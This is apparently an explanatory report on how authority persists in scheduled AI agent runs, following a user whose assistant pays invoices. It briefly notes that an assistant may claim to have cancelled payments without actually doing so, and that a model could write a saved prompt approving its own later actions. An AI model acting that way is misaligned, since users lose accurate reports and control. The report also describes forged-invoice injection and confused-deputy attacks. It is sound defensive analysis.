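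For Ana's run, the ceiling would be 500 euros. If her limit fell to 200, the epoch would change and any waiting payment would need a new check. If her limit rose to 20,000, the run's authority would still be 500, so the epoch would stay the same and waiting payments could go ahead. Shajari has tested the design only with scripted trading scenarios and a simulated broker. The protection also depends on a checkpoint right before the action takes effect, and for Ana's payments that checkpoint would probably have to be at the payment service.

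In *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to each tool call. A call has to pass the tool's ordinary permission check and stay within what the user granted for the session. In their example, a user asks an assistant to find free meeting times in her calendar. The assistant also has standing access to her mail, so an ordinary check would let it search her messages and write to a colleague about a new time. Their system lets it read the calendar but blocks the mail search, because the grant for this task covers only the calendar. They use the term "authorization drift" for a series of permitted calls that goes beyond the original task.

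The system was tested on 1,248 constructed workflows and missed none of the 1,008 that contained something it should block, while the best of the simpler methods missed 509. The workflows covered the same patterns of drift that the system's rules were designed to catch, so this result is less impressive than it looks. On a selected set of plans written by language models, the system caught 92.8% of the cases it should have blocked, compared with 68.8% for the best simpler method. Neither figure includes legitimate calls that a system blocks by mistake.

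Such mistakes could affect Ana. The current version blocks a step that depends on the results of more than one earlier step, so it might block a payment if the assistant took the amount from an email and the bank details from a supplier file. But comparing an invoice with a trusted file would protect her from altered bank details.

Zhang and colleagues assume that a trusted part of the system supplies the user's grant and that the grant already reflects what she wants. Shajari also starts from a ceiling that someone has set. Ana's 500-euro limit is still only words in a prompt. Until someone turns them into a limit that a program can check, the product has no T on Friday and can use only S or N.

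## What still runs after the user changes their mind?

On Friday at 08:55, five minutes before the run is due, Ana decides that the assistant shouldn't pay any invoices after all, because a colleague will pay them. She is on the train with her phone and could act on this decision in several places. The table also covers what happens if she leaves the company. It assumes that each step does only what its name suggests.

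| What Ana does | What it stops | What can still run |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the assistant in chat | Nothing, until the assistant changes the schedule | The 09:00 run |
| Pauses or deletes the schedule | Later runs of that schedule | A run in progress, other schedules, other uses of the connection |
| Disconnects the payment connector in the product | New access tokens for the product | A run that already has an access token, anyone who can use a copied refresh token |
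| Revokes the grant at the payment service | New access tokens for everyone, including a thief | Access tokens that the service still accepts, payments it has already queued |
| Leaves the company | Whatever her employer closes | Anything her employer doesn't know about |

If Ana types "don't pay the invoices today" into a chat, only that conversation receives the message. In many products the 09:00 run is a new session that receives only the saved prompt, so her message affects the run only if the assistant edits, pauses or deletes the schedule. A model can reply that it has cancelled the payments without using the tool that cancels them, so Ana should check the list of schedules rather than rely on the reply.

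A schedule determines when a session starts, so deleting it at 08:55 prevents the 09:00 run. If the user deletes it at 09:02, the session has already started and may keep running, and she would have to stop it separately.

When a user disconnects the payment service, a well-designed product deletes its stored refresh token and also sends the payment service a request to cancel it. If the product only deletes its own copy, the grant is still valid at the payment service, and any other copy of the token may still work. Revoking the grant at the payment service makes every copy useless.

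But revoking the grant leaves the schedule in place, so the run would still start at 09:00 every Friday and fail. If Ana later reconnected the payment service for some other purpose, the run could start paying invoices again. To end the job, she has to delete the schedule as well as revoke the grant.

### From revocation to refusal

A product can ask the authorization server to cancel a token using RFC 7009, a standard the IETF published in 2013. It sends the token to the server's revocation address and proves which client it is. The server checks that it issued the token to that client, then cancels it. If the token is a refresh token and the server supports revoking access tokens, it should also cancel the access tokens from the same grant. Ana can also revoke the grant on the payment service's own settings page, without the product's cooperation.

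Revoking a refresh token works at once because the authorization server handles every use of it. An access token goes to the payment service's API instead. Many access tokens are signed documents that state the user, the scopes and an expiry time. The API can quickly check the signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server. But revocation changes neither, so a token that Ana has revoked still passes this check until it expires.

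Token introspection, which the IETF published in 2015 as RFC 7662, closes this gap. The API sends the token to the authorization server, which reports whether the token is active and usually adds details such as its scopes. This adds a request to every call. To save time, an API can cache each response for a few minutes, but it may then accept a revoked token until the cached response expires.

A sign-in service can also notify other services when, for example, a session ends or a user's credentials change. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has defined a set of messages for this called the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile. The API doesn't have to ask about every call, but the two services must have set up the connection beforehand, the message has to arrive, and the receiving service has to act on it.

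Suppose that Ana used the assistant at 08:40 to look up an old payment, and the product kept the access token from that request.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 08:40 | The product gets a 60-minute access token for the payment service |
| 08:55 | Ana revokes the grant |
| 09:00 | The scheduled run starts and uses the stored access token |
| 09:40 | The access token expires, and the product can't get another |

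If the API checks only the signature and expiry, it accepts the token until 09:40, 45 minutes after Ana revoked the grant. If it checks the token with the authorization server on every call, it rejects the run's first request at 09:00.

### How many calls get through

The number of calls that a revoked token can still make is at most the call rate multiplied by the token's remaining lifetime. Let r be the number of calls per minute, E the time at which the token expires, and S the time at which the run starts or the user revokes the grant, whichever is later. The bound is

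r × (E − S)

Ten calls a minute from 09:00 to 09:40 is 10 × 40 = 400 calls. If the run had already been working at 08:55, it could have made up to 450 calls in the 45 minutes to 09:40.

| How the API checks the token | Accepts it until | Most calls from 09:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Signature and expiry only | 09:40 | 400 |
| Asks the authorization server, keeps answers for ten minutes, last asked at 08:54 | 09:04 | 40 |
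| Asks the authorization server about every call | 08:55 | 0 |
| Signature and expiry, plus a revocation signal that arrives at 08:56 | 08:56 | 0 |

Ana's job needs far fewer than 400 calls. If there are twelve invoices and each needs three calls to look up the supplier, make the payment and confirm it, the job makes 36 calls, which take less than four minutes. The run would pay every invoice before 09:04, so an API that reused its answers for ten minutes would protect Ana no better than one that never checked for revocation. A short job can finish before a revocation takes effect, even when the delay is brief.

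*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) calculates the bound from the token's full lifetime, to cover a user who revokes a grant just after the product gets a new token. For Ana, the bound would be 10 × 60 = 600 calls. Parakhin, an engineer at the sign-in company Okta, compares access tokens to the copies of data that processors keep in their caches. When the original changes, every copy is out of date until something corrects it. The paper compares four ways to correct an outdated token when an agent's permission has ended, and tests them in a simulation. In one scenario, an agent that updates sales records makes 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time.

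| Method | Limit on unauthorized calls | Calls in the sales scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Notify every agent | Call rate × network delay | 500 |
| Agents check at intervals | Call rate × (network delay + interval) | 2,400 |
| The credential expires after a set time | Call rate × lifetime | 6,000 |
| The credential expires after n uses | n | 50 |

Only the limit on uses caps unauthorized calls at a number that doesn't grow with the agent's speed. But the 120-fold difference between 6,000 and 50 comes from the settings, a lifetime of 60 ticks and a limit of 50 uses. In a slower banking scenario, the two methods performed about equally well: the time limit allowed an average of 29.9 unauthorized calls, and the limit on uses allowed 32.3. The figure of 2,400 assumes a network delay of one tick, although the scenario's stated delay is five.

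Tallam cites this work as a formal proof, but it gives proof sketches and simulates at most ten agents. Tallam's conclusion that "time-based revocation is architecturally wrong for autonomous agents" is too strong. Parakhin advises against time-limited credentials only for agents that make more than about ten calls a second, which is sixty times Ana's rate.

For a weekly job, a limit on uses alone could be worse than an expiry time. Suppose the assistant has a credential that allows 100 calls and never expires, and Ana revokes her grant just after the product gets it. With 36 calls per run, the assistant could complete two more Friday runs and most of a third before it had to ask for a new credential. A credential with both limits avoids this. Its bound is

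min(n, r × (E − S))

With a limit of 20 calls and the 08:40 token, the run would get through six invoices and part of a seventh. Parakhin acknowledges that a limit on uses restricts how many calls an agent makes but not how much harm each call does. He also points out that an agent keeps whatever it read before the revocation. If Friday's run has already read Ana's mail, revoking access to the mailbox won't remove those messages from the session.

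### Stopping a run that has already started

If Ana opens the product at 09:02, presses Stop, and sees a message confirming the cancellation, she will probably assume that no more payments will go out. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this assumption in six open-source agent frameworks. The tests used small programs without a language model, so any failure came from the framework. Each program started a tool, cancelled the run while the tool was working, and recorded whether the tool's action still took place after the framework had reported the cancellation.

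In all five Python frameworks (LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI), a tool running on a worker thread still completed its action despite cancellation. A worker thread is a separate line of execution inside a program, and Python can't safely force one to stop in the middle of a slow operation. Khan also tested three of these frameworks with an asynchronous tool, which Python can interrupt while it waits, and cancellation stopped it in all three. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even the asynchronous tool finished its action.

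So whether Ana's Stop button works may depend on the payment tool's code, which she can't see. If the payment goes through after the product reports a cancellation, her colleague may pay the same invoice again by hand. The payment service's records are a better guide to whether the invoice was paid than the product's status message.

Time limits had similar problems. In both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework, a tool could complete its action after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI waited for the tool to finish before reporting a timeout. The OpenAI framework didn't allow a time limit on a tool it couldn't interrupt, which at least warns the developer.

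Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that keeps long-running jobs going through crashes and restarts. A tool that sent regular progress messages, called heartbeats, received the cancellation and stopped. Without heartbeats, the same tool completed its action after the caller had received the cancellation. Temporal documents this behaviour, so a developer who reads the documentation can avoid it.

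A user's refusal can also come too late. Five of the six frameworks can pause for a person's approval before an action. In all five, the pause held back one branch of the work, while an action the model had requested at the same time went ahead. For example, a run might ask Ana to approve a change to a supplier's record while it pays that supplier. If she refuses because the supplier looks suspicious, the payment has already gone through.

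When real models ran tasks on unmodified frameworks, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs. Khan wrote tasks that made it possible, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. On more realistic customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time and it didn't happen.

Khan's remedy is a separate program called SoundGate, which every action must pass through before it affects anything outside. Once someone cancels a run, SoundGate blocks further actions from it, even if the framework is still running them. It blocked every failure that the tests had found and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if every route to the outside service goes through it, so a payment tool with its own direct connection would bypass the check.

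### Work that a service has already accepted

If Ana stops her assistant, a payment that the payment service has already authorized and queued may still go through. *When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes between ending new authorizations and ending the work that earlier ones allowed. The service can refuse every new request from the assistant and still carry out one it has already approved.

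One experiment used Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across many servers:

1. A user with the necessary permission asked Kubernetes to create a small configuration record.
2. Kubernetes checked the permission and approved the request. The experimenter then paused it before Kubernetes saved the record.
3. The experimenter deleted the permission and confirmed that Kubernetes refused a new request of the same kind.
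4. The experimenter released the paused request.

Kubernetes saved the record in all 30 trials. When Santos-Grueiro added another permission check after the pause, Kubernetes saved none of the 30, and 30 requests from users who still had permission went through normally. A very small gap remains between the added check and saving the record, because they are separate steps. Ana's payments would need this late check at the payment service.

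Emptying a queue may not stop all the work either. In another experiment, the experimenter deleted the messages waiting in NATS, a system that passes messages between programs, and its counters showed none left. But NATS had already delivered one message to a program, and in all 30 trials that program completed the requested action. Likewise, if Ana cleared a list of pending payments, a payment could still be under way even though the list was empty.

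Santos-Grueiro's most detailed work is on Kafka, which stores streams of records on several servers. After someone removed a user's permission to write, Kafka reported the deletion as complete before every server had applied it. In all ten trials, a server that hadn't yet applied it accepted another record. Even after every server had applied the deletion, a request that had passed its permission check earlier could still write its record.

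The solution in Kafka tracked each request that had passed the check under the old permission and reported success only when all of them had finished. In ten trials, no records from the old permission appeared after that report. The full version reduced the number of records Kafka could handle by 15% to 19%. This approach would still let through a payment that had already passed the check, but once the service reported success, Ana would know that no more payments could follow.

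The experimenter paused requests at the worst possible moment, so "30 out of 30" shows that the gap exists, not how often it would affect anyone. One person also designed all the scenarios, and the paper doesn't estimate how common they are. Ana is unlikely to revoke her grant in the instant between a check and a payment, but the risk is much greater if the payment service checks her rights at 09:00 and sends its payments in a batch at noon.

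Retries create another kind of leftover work. Zhou and Zhang's survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), points out that an agent may repeat an operation when the outcome of the previous attempt is unclear. Santos-Grueiro produced such duplicates in NATS in all ten trials. Giving each authorized action a unique identifier prevented them, but only while NATS stored the identifiers.

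Zhou and Zhang also mention that an agent can hand part of a task to another agent, which may keep working after the first agent has changed its plan. If Ana's assistant gave half the invoices to a second agent at 09:00, stopping the assistant at 09:02 might not stop the second agent.

### Ending one grant everywhere

By now Ana's decision may have to reach the schedule, several tokens, a second agent and a queue at the payment service. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a way to establish that none of these can still act on her old grant, a state it calls root-scoped quiescence. The root is the original grant of authority, here Ana's permission for the payment job. Quiescence means that the grant can't cause any new protected action, such as a payment, and that the system has accounted for everything the grant had already set in motion.

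The method relies on two separate changes, the cut and the fence. The cut is an entry in a central record that ends the current version of the grant, so nobody can issue or pass on new authority under that version. The fence is a rule that makes the receiving service refuse any action under the old version.

Suppose that Ana's grant is at version 7:

1. At 08:55 she withdraws it. The central record ends version 7, so the assistant can't give version 7 authority to another agent or create a new job with it.
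2. At 08:56 the payment service, which doesn't yet have the fence, accepts a payment that the assistant had prepared earlier under version 7.
3. At 08:57 the payment service adds the fence.
4. At 09:00 the scheduled run presents a payment under version 7, and the service refuses it.

The 08:56 payment doesn't break the rule, but the service has to issue a receipt for it, so that Ana can find out about it. Each service keeps its own ordered log. If b is the position of the fence in a service's log, and k is the position of any payment it accepted under version 7, quiescence requires

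k < b

The rule compares positions only within one service's log, so different services don't need to agree on the exact time.

The protocol also has to account for messages in transit between services. The assistant's system might report that it has nothing left to send, and the payment service might report that it has nothing waiting, while a payment request is still in transit between them. Zhu and Wang therefore give each message an identifier and require a record of what happened to it.

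A checking program then combines the evidence and gives one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means every service has a fence and the records account for all the earlier work. "Not quiescent" means the program found something that could still act. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing, and waiting longer doesn't change the verdict to "quiescent".

The design also avoids stopping too much. Suppose Ana and a colleague each independently authorized the same agent to pay the same invoice. If Ana withdraws her grant, the agent may continue under the colleague's, but only after a new authorization decision for the same payment. It can't relabel Ana's payment as the colleague's. If the payment required both authorizations, the agent has to stop.

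Zhu and Wang tested the design in 17 cases on one computer.

| What they tested | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation alone | 2 | The action went through both times |
| A cut without a fence | 1 | The action went through |
| A cut and a fence | 2 | The service refused the action both times |
| A cut and a fence, with a restart or a process that had old data | 2 | The service refused the action both times |
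| Work that another grant also allowed | 1 | It continued under the other grant |
| A missing fence, or a service that revealed too little | 2 | Indeterminate |
| Two actions that the service accepted before the fence | 1 | Quiescent, with a receipt for each |
| Unfinished work, or a message in transit | 2 | Not quiescent |
| A repeated request for the final certificate | 1 | An exact repeat got the same certificate, and altered ones failed |
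| An action that needed two grants but had only one | 1 | Refused |
| An unregistered message in the evidence | 1 | Refused |
| An attempt to reopen a finished message | 1 | Refused |

The cancellation cases show why a Stop button isn't enough. A worker program scheduled an action and reported that it was ready. The controlling program sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged, but the worker then presented the action to the receiving service anyway. The service accepted the action because the cancellation had gone only to the worker, leaving the authorization valid at the service.

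The cut alone failed for a similar reason. It blocked new grants of authority, but the worker already had its authority, and the service had no rule against using it. With such a rule in place as a fence, the service refused the same action. The order of events was the same each time, so the difference was due to the fence.

All 17 cases produced the expected results. A separate checking program confirmed them and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately falsified. This is good evidence that their software follows their design, but little evidence that the design would work with Ana's mail provider and payment service. The test used a local program instead of a real provider, and the "actions" were only entries in a file.

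The design also depends on having a complete list of the services that Ana's authority might have reached, and on each of them adding a fence. If even one service can't add a fence or doesn't report its remaining work, the verdict is indeterminate. Ordinary OAuth revocation doesn't provide the necessary receipts or an account of queued work. If Ana's company tried this today, the verdict would likely be "indeterminate" for most of her connections, though that would still be more accurate than a message that the task has stopped.

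### When the user leaves the company

If Ana leaves, her employer will probably close her company login on her last day. The Friday run never needed her to sign in, so it may still pay invoices the following Friday if the payment service keeps its own list of users and nobody removes her from it. Ana is the person most likely to notice, but she will no longer be able to open the assistant.

Glean would pause Ana's schedule once she lost access to the agent. In a product without such a rule, whether the schedule keeps running depends on which of her accounts her employer closes and whether the product checks them before a run. A signal from the company's sign-in system could end her access to the payment service on the same day, if both systems support it.

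The employer may also be unable to see the schedule. If Ana connected the company's payment service to an assistant that she pays for herself, the schedule belongs to her personal account. No administrator at the company can pause it, and she can still log in to that account after she leaves the company. The company can stop the payments only at the payment service, by removing her rights and revoking the assistant's grant.

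This is a good reason to start with the payment service even when the company has access to the product. Revoking Ana's grant there also stops schedules that nobody has found, although it doesn't cancel access tokens that haven't expired or payments already in the queue. An administrator can then look for the schedules. If the company still wants the invoices paid, a colleague should set up the job under his own authority, because a schedule that keeps using Ana's grant makes payments in the name of someone who no longer works there.

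## Does an approval given in one session still count in a later run?

When Ana tried out the job on Monday, the assistant stopped before its first payment and asked for permission. She clicked "always allow", and the agent program saved her answer as a standing approval. How much of Friday's work it covers depends on what the program recorded.

A standing approval is typically a line in a settings file that, unlike the account connection Ana made in the spring, is never sent to the payment service. The agent program checks that line to determine whether to ask Ana before sending a request. If Friday's run has the connection but no approval, it may stop at the first invoice and wait for her. With the approval but no working connection, the program sends the request without asking her, and the payment service rejects it.

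Ana has to remove the assistant's grant and her saved approval separately. If she revokes the grant at the payment service, her "always allow" may stay in the file. If she then reconnects the assistant in March for some other purpose, it could make payments without asking. If she instead deletes the "always allow" line, the program will ask again, but the assistant will still have access to the payment service.

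### What the program writes down

When Claude Code asks to run "npm test", a command that starts a project's automated tests, the user can answer "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", where the asterisk stands for any further text. Claude Code then saves a rule at the top of the repository, and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. But an approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Some prompts offer no lasting option, because Anthropic offers one only when the prompt can show the user everything it would allow.

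A program can match a later action against a stored approval by the name of the tool, the start of the command or the exact command. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how eight coding agents do this. They traced the link between the user's click and the later check in each program's source code, then tested the running programs by changing one part of an action at a time to see whether the program asked for approval again.

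Four of the eight save a clicked approval as a reusable rule. Suppose an agent tries to run "python3 pay.py acme 320", which uses a payment script at Ana's company to pay 320 euros to a supplier called Acme, and Ana clicks "always allow".

| Program | What it stores | What Ana's approval would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the shell tool | Any shell command |
| Gemini CLI | The program's name, python3 | Any Python script |
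| Codex | The start of the command, such as "python3 pay.py" | Any supplier and any amount |
| OpenCode | The whole command | The same payment, as often as the agent makes it |

Even OpenCode's exact match would let the agent pay Acme's 320-euro invoice twice, because the command contains no date or invoice number. The command also names the script without recording its contents, so if a colleague rewrites pay.py in October, Ana's approval covers the new version.

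These programs also differ in where an approval applies. Codex saves approvals as rules in the user's settings folder and doesn't record the project or the reason, so the rules also apply in other projects. OpenCode limits each approval to one project. Of the other four agents, Cline and Continue keep permissions as settings, OpenHands keeps an approval within one conversation, and Aider stores refusals.

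Claude Code's users can write rules of all three widths, and they can also write rules that make it ask or refuse. It checks "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules, and stops at the first match. A broad "ask" rule therefore overrides a narrower "allow" rule, so a user who wants to see every payment can write an "ask" rule that applies even to payments covered by an earlier approval.

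But a user can't store a narrow approval for a connector's payment tool in this way. When Claude Code loads a settings file, it skips any rule for an MCP tool that specifies the tool's arguments. An "allow" rule can name the payment tool but can't set a 500-euro limit, so it would also allow a payment of 5,000 euros.

### How approvals add up

One approval may seem harmless, but they accumulate. Zhang and colleagues measured this with Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for testing agents. They let approvals build up over a number of ordinary tasks, then looked at actions from other tasks. They counted only actions that would have needed approval at the start, and calculated

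share = actions the program now allows without asking ÷ actions that needed approval at the start

Goose reached 1.00 after one task, and from then on it requested approval for none of the actions that had originally needed it. Gemini CLI went from 0.12 after one task to 0.44 after two and 0.84 after 64. After 64 tasks, Codex reached only 0.12 and OpenCode 0.11.

Goose's result is presumably so extreme because command-line work mostly goes through the shell tool, and Goose stores only that tool's name when the user approves an action. One approval would cover less in an agent that used separate tools for mail, files and payments. The figures also depend on the user choosing the lasting option, since someone who always clicks "allow once" leaves no approvals for later runs.

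It is a little surprising that Codex and OpenCode ended up so close, because matching only the start of a command should succeed more often than matching all of it. But the result also depends on how often later tasks repeat earlier commands, and a weekly job repeats them much more than a varied set of benchmark tasks does. If Ana's assistant uses the same command to fetch the invoices every Friday, even exact matching would stop that approval prompt after the first week. The payment commands would still differ whenever the supplier or amount changed.

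In security tests, the stored approvals made some agents more likely to carry out harmful actions without asking. Narrower matching reduced this effect but didn't always remove it.

### Approvals that end with the task

A product could avoid this build-up by discarding every approval when a task ends, but then Friday's run would also start with none. If Ana has twelve invoices a week and each needs her approval, the assistant would ask her about 600 times a year, always at a time when she may be on a train.

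Zhang and colleagues suggest a compromise: the program stores an approval with the facts that made it reasonable, and asks again only if those facts change. For Ana, the program could store the supplier's bank details with her approval, then pay the same account without asking but hold any payment to a new account until she approves it. Zhang and colleagues leave open which facts a program should store. The bank account is an obvious choice for a payment, but it is much harder to decide what counts as a change for "run this script".

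Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, takes the stricter approach and ends permission with the piece of work that needed it. His system, Portico, sits between the model and its tools and follows a written contract for each task. In his example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program:

1. The agent starts with access to one source file and its test.
2. It requests a second file. The contract lists this file as available on request, so Portico gives the agent a handle, a reference that works only while the grant lasts.
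3. The agent edits the second file, and the tests pass.
4. Portico cancels the handle. If the agent tries to use it again, Portico refuses.

Portico opens grants under the contract's rules and closes them after trusted events, such as a test that Portico itself ran. The model can't keep a grant open by writing that it still needs the file. Once the grant closes, the agent needs a new event, such as a person's approval or the start of a new phase of work, to get the same access back.

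To isolate the effect of cancellation, Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that gave the agent the same access at the same moments but never took it back. When the agent tried to use the access again after the work had ended, Portico blocked it in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten. Both designs should behave this way, so the test mainly confirms that the software works.

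The more informative result is that Portico left more work unfinished. On a set of coding tasks, many of which needed extra access, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of permitted tools. In a separate test on real code repositories, it completed 31 of 42 runs, while the version without cancellation completed all 42. Some of these runs failed because the permission ended too early or the contract offered no way to renew it. In others, the model didn't ask again. The main tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, a fairly small model. In a small additional test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each completed all three tasks under Portico, so it may leave less work unfinished with stronger models.

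For Ana's job, a contract could treat the start of each Friday's run as the event that opens a new grant. The assistant's access would then end after every run and return a week later without a prompt. This would be an improvement because it would stop Friday's permission from being used for other work. But, as with her refresh token, the schedule would keep renewing the permission. Someone would also have to write the contract, and Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how much work that takes.

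### When the task description is the approval

Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, propose removing most of these prompts by treating the user's description of a task as permission for exactly the actions it implies. An OAuth scope can let an agent make transfers, but it usually doesn't specify which transfer the user asked for. In their system, PAuth, each service determines itself which actions the task permits.

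In their example, a user wants to pay a quarter of her Citi credit card balance from her Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. She signs the text of the task, and both banks receive it. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program, and ordinary software turns the program into a rule that Chase should expect only a transfer to Citi for a quarter of the balance. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter the figure on the way. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a transfer of $300. If the agent requests $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

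Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and on 634 calls that departed from them, for example by changing the amount or skipping a condition. PAuth stopped all 634 calls and prompted the user about them. When the task descriptions contained every necessary detail, it let all 100 tasks through without a prompt. With the original wording, 29 of the 100 tasks triggered a prompt because the description referred to a file or message, or left something out.

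Those questions are a small nuisance to someone at their desk, but each could stall a scheduled run. Ana's job has this problem because the suppliers and amounts are in mail that hasn't arrived when she schedules the job. PAuth treats any value that a language model has to extract from a document as unpredictable, and no payment can match it. The payment service would therefore prompt her about every invoice.

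Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent look up such details first and put them into the task description for the user to confirm. But the invoices don't exist yet on Monday, and Ana isn't there to confirm the details on Friday. PAuth would suit her rent much better, because she could state the amount and the landlord's account in advance.

The tests were also favourable to PAuth because the descriptions were mostly unambiguous and all the tools the tasks needed were available. In practice, a bank would have to run a language model on each customer's task and would see the task's full text, including any parts unrelated to the bank.

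PAuth's permissions expire when the task ends. Ana would therefore have to sign the rent instruction every month, unless her first signature covered every later run. That signature would again be a standing approval, though a much narrower one than permission to use the payment tool. Zhang and colleagues tested only PAuth's rule that approvals apply to the current task, without its checks on where each value came from. The rule eliminated carry-over from earlier tasks, but repeated actions needed approval each time.

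### A saved prompt isn't consent

PAuth can accept a signed description as permission because each service checks the agent's calls against that description. Services that receive calls from Claude Code's cloud tasks don't make that check, and under Anthropic's rule a saved prompt can't serve as approval. A fired trigger shows that an authorized session stored the prompt earlier, but not that the user is present or has seen the action Claude is about to take.

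The rule makes sense partly because Claude may have written the prompt. If the saved prompt counted as consent, a sentence such as "Ana approves all payments" could let Claude approve its own actions in a later run. Even if Ana had typed the sentence, she would have done so before the invoices arrived.

Anthropic is even more cautious about text that a program attaches when it starts a task, such as an error report. Claude Code labels this text as untrusted data and tells Claude not to follow instructions in it unless the saved prompt says to. Ana can approve an action in a live message. Her saved prompt can only assign work, and by default the attached text can't assign work or approve actions.

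But the rule affects only actions that need approval. A run can still read mail and use its other connectors, including those that write. When it reaches an action that would normally need the user's approval, the outcome depends on how the run started.

| How Claude Code runs | What happens without the user |
|---|---|
| Cloud task in auto mode | A classifier model allows or blocks the action; an "ask" rule makes the run wait |
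| Desktop task that asks for approval | A matching standing approval lets the action through; otherwise the run waits |
| Non-interactive run in Manual mode, for example from cron | Claude Code refuses the action unless a stored rule or the company's own code allows it |

In auto mode, then, a payment isn't blocked just because the user hasn't consented to it. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar systems or seem to result from hostile content. To check whether a payment goes beyond the request, it presumably has to compare the payment with the saved prompt. So although the prompt can't approve a 320-euro payment, it can make the payment look like what Ana asked for, and the payment may go through as if she had approved it.

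Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Anthropic warns that the mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations, which surely include paying suppliers.

In desktop tasks, an "always allow" click from months ago can still let an action through, though a saved prompt can't serve as consent there either if Anthropic applies the same principle. The prompt and the click both predate Friday's invoices, but the user clicked while looking at a specific action, and the program can compare a later action with the stored rule without using a model to interpret it. This is a reasonable basis for treating them differently when the action is "run the tests", but a much weaker one for a payment tool if the rule records only the tool's name.

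Anthropic lists a desktop task's saved approvals in an "Always allowed" panel, where the user can withdraw them. The "allow" rules in the user's general settings also apply to the task's runs, so clearing the panel may not bring back every prompt.

An "ask" rule for the payment tool would put the rule about consent into practice. The assistant could find the invoices at 09:00, prepare the first payment, and wait. Ana could open the run when she got off the train, look at the supplier and the amount, and answer. The suppliers would be paid a few hours later, and the approval would come from someone who had seen the invoice.

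## How can a scheduled run misuse authority granted for something else?

A run can stay within Ana's permissions and still serve someone else's purpose. The run is then a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program that uses its own authority for a purpose set by someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

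Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into runnable programs, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output. The rest happened in stages:

1. Tymshare's engineers changed the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, and to save them in a file in SYSX.
2. So that the compiler could write this file, they gave it a licence to write any file in SYSX.
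3. A user learned the name of the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX, and gave it as the file for debugging output.
4. The operating system found that the compiler had the licence and let it open the file. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and Tymshare, and could not indicate which one it was using when it opened a file. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between them, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority.

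The code that wrote the debugging output was originally correct, but it became dangerous when the engineers later added the licence for an unrelated reason. A scheduled instruction can become dangerous in the same way, even if nobody changes it.

Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives an exact definition. Let U be the party who makes a request, D the deputy, and (o, r) the privilege of performing operation o on resource r. D is a confused deputy if U's request causes D to perform (o, r) and

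(o, r) ∉ Priv(U), but (o, r) ∈ Priv(D)

where Priv is the set of privileges each party holds. By this definition alone, Ana's assistant would be a confused deputy every Friday, since suppliers can't move money out of the company's account and their invoices cause the assistant to do it. Gallo therefore also considers whether U was entitled to cause the action, even without the right to perform it directly. A supplier with a genuine bill for 320 euros may cause a payment of 320 euros, because Ana set up the job for that purpose. A fraudster with a forged bill may not.

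### What can change between Monday and Friday

The simplest change is in what the run reads. On Thursday a fraudster emails Ana a forged invoice for 320 euros, and on Friday the run pays it, using Ana's authority for the fraudster's purpose. He needed only her email address, not access to her schedule or the payment service. The same email might have fooled the assistant on Monday, but Ana would have had a chance to notice.

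*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the source of an instruction part of the test for whether an action is legitimate. It counts signed-in users as authenticated sources, and web pages, outside files and logged-out users as unauthenticated ones. Ana is logged out on Friday, so a literal reading would put her saved prompt in the same class as the fraudster's email. A product can avoid this by recording that she was signed in when she saved the prompt.

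Someone else can also edit a scheduled job. Suppose a colleague in marketing can edit Ana's job but can't pay suppliers, and the job keeps using her connections after his edit. On Wednesday he adds a sentence about a printing firm whose bill the accounts office has refused to pay. Friday's run uses Ana's authority to pay the printer for his purpose, and the payment service records the payment under her name. This fits the definition whatever his intentions, because he had no right to make the payment. GitLab's ownership rule prevents this because the edited job would run with his permissions.

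A name in a prompt can come to refer to something else even if nobody edits the prompt. Suppose the invoices arrive in a shared folder instead of by mail, and Ana's prompt refers to "the invoices folder", which only the accounts office can add files to. On Wednesday an administrator archives the folder and creates a new one with the same name that everyone in the company can add files to. Someone in another department adds a bill for a private purchase, and Friday's run uses Ana's authority to pay it. The administrator did nothing wrong and may not have known about the schedule.

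If every bill in the new folder had been genuine, the run would still have read a folder Ana didn't mean, but nobody would have gained the use of her authority. For a changed name to make the run a confused deputy, someone without the right to pay must also influence what the name now refers to.

### Joining the right to the object

Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that identifies an object and gives its holder the right to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply a capability for the file to receive debugging output. A user without the right to write to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

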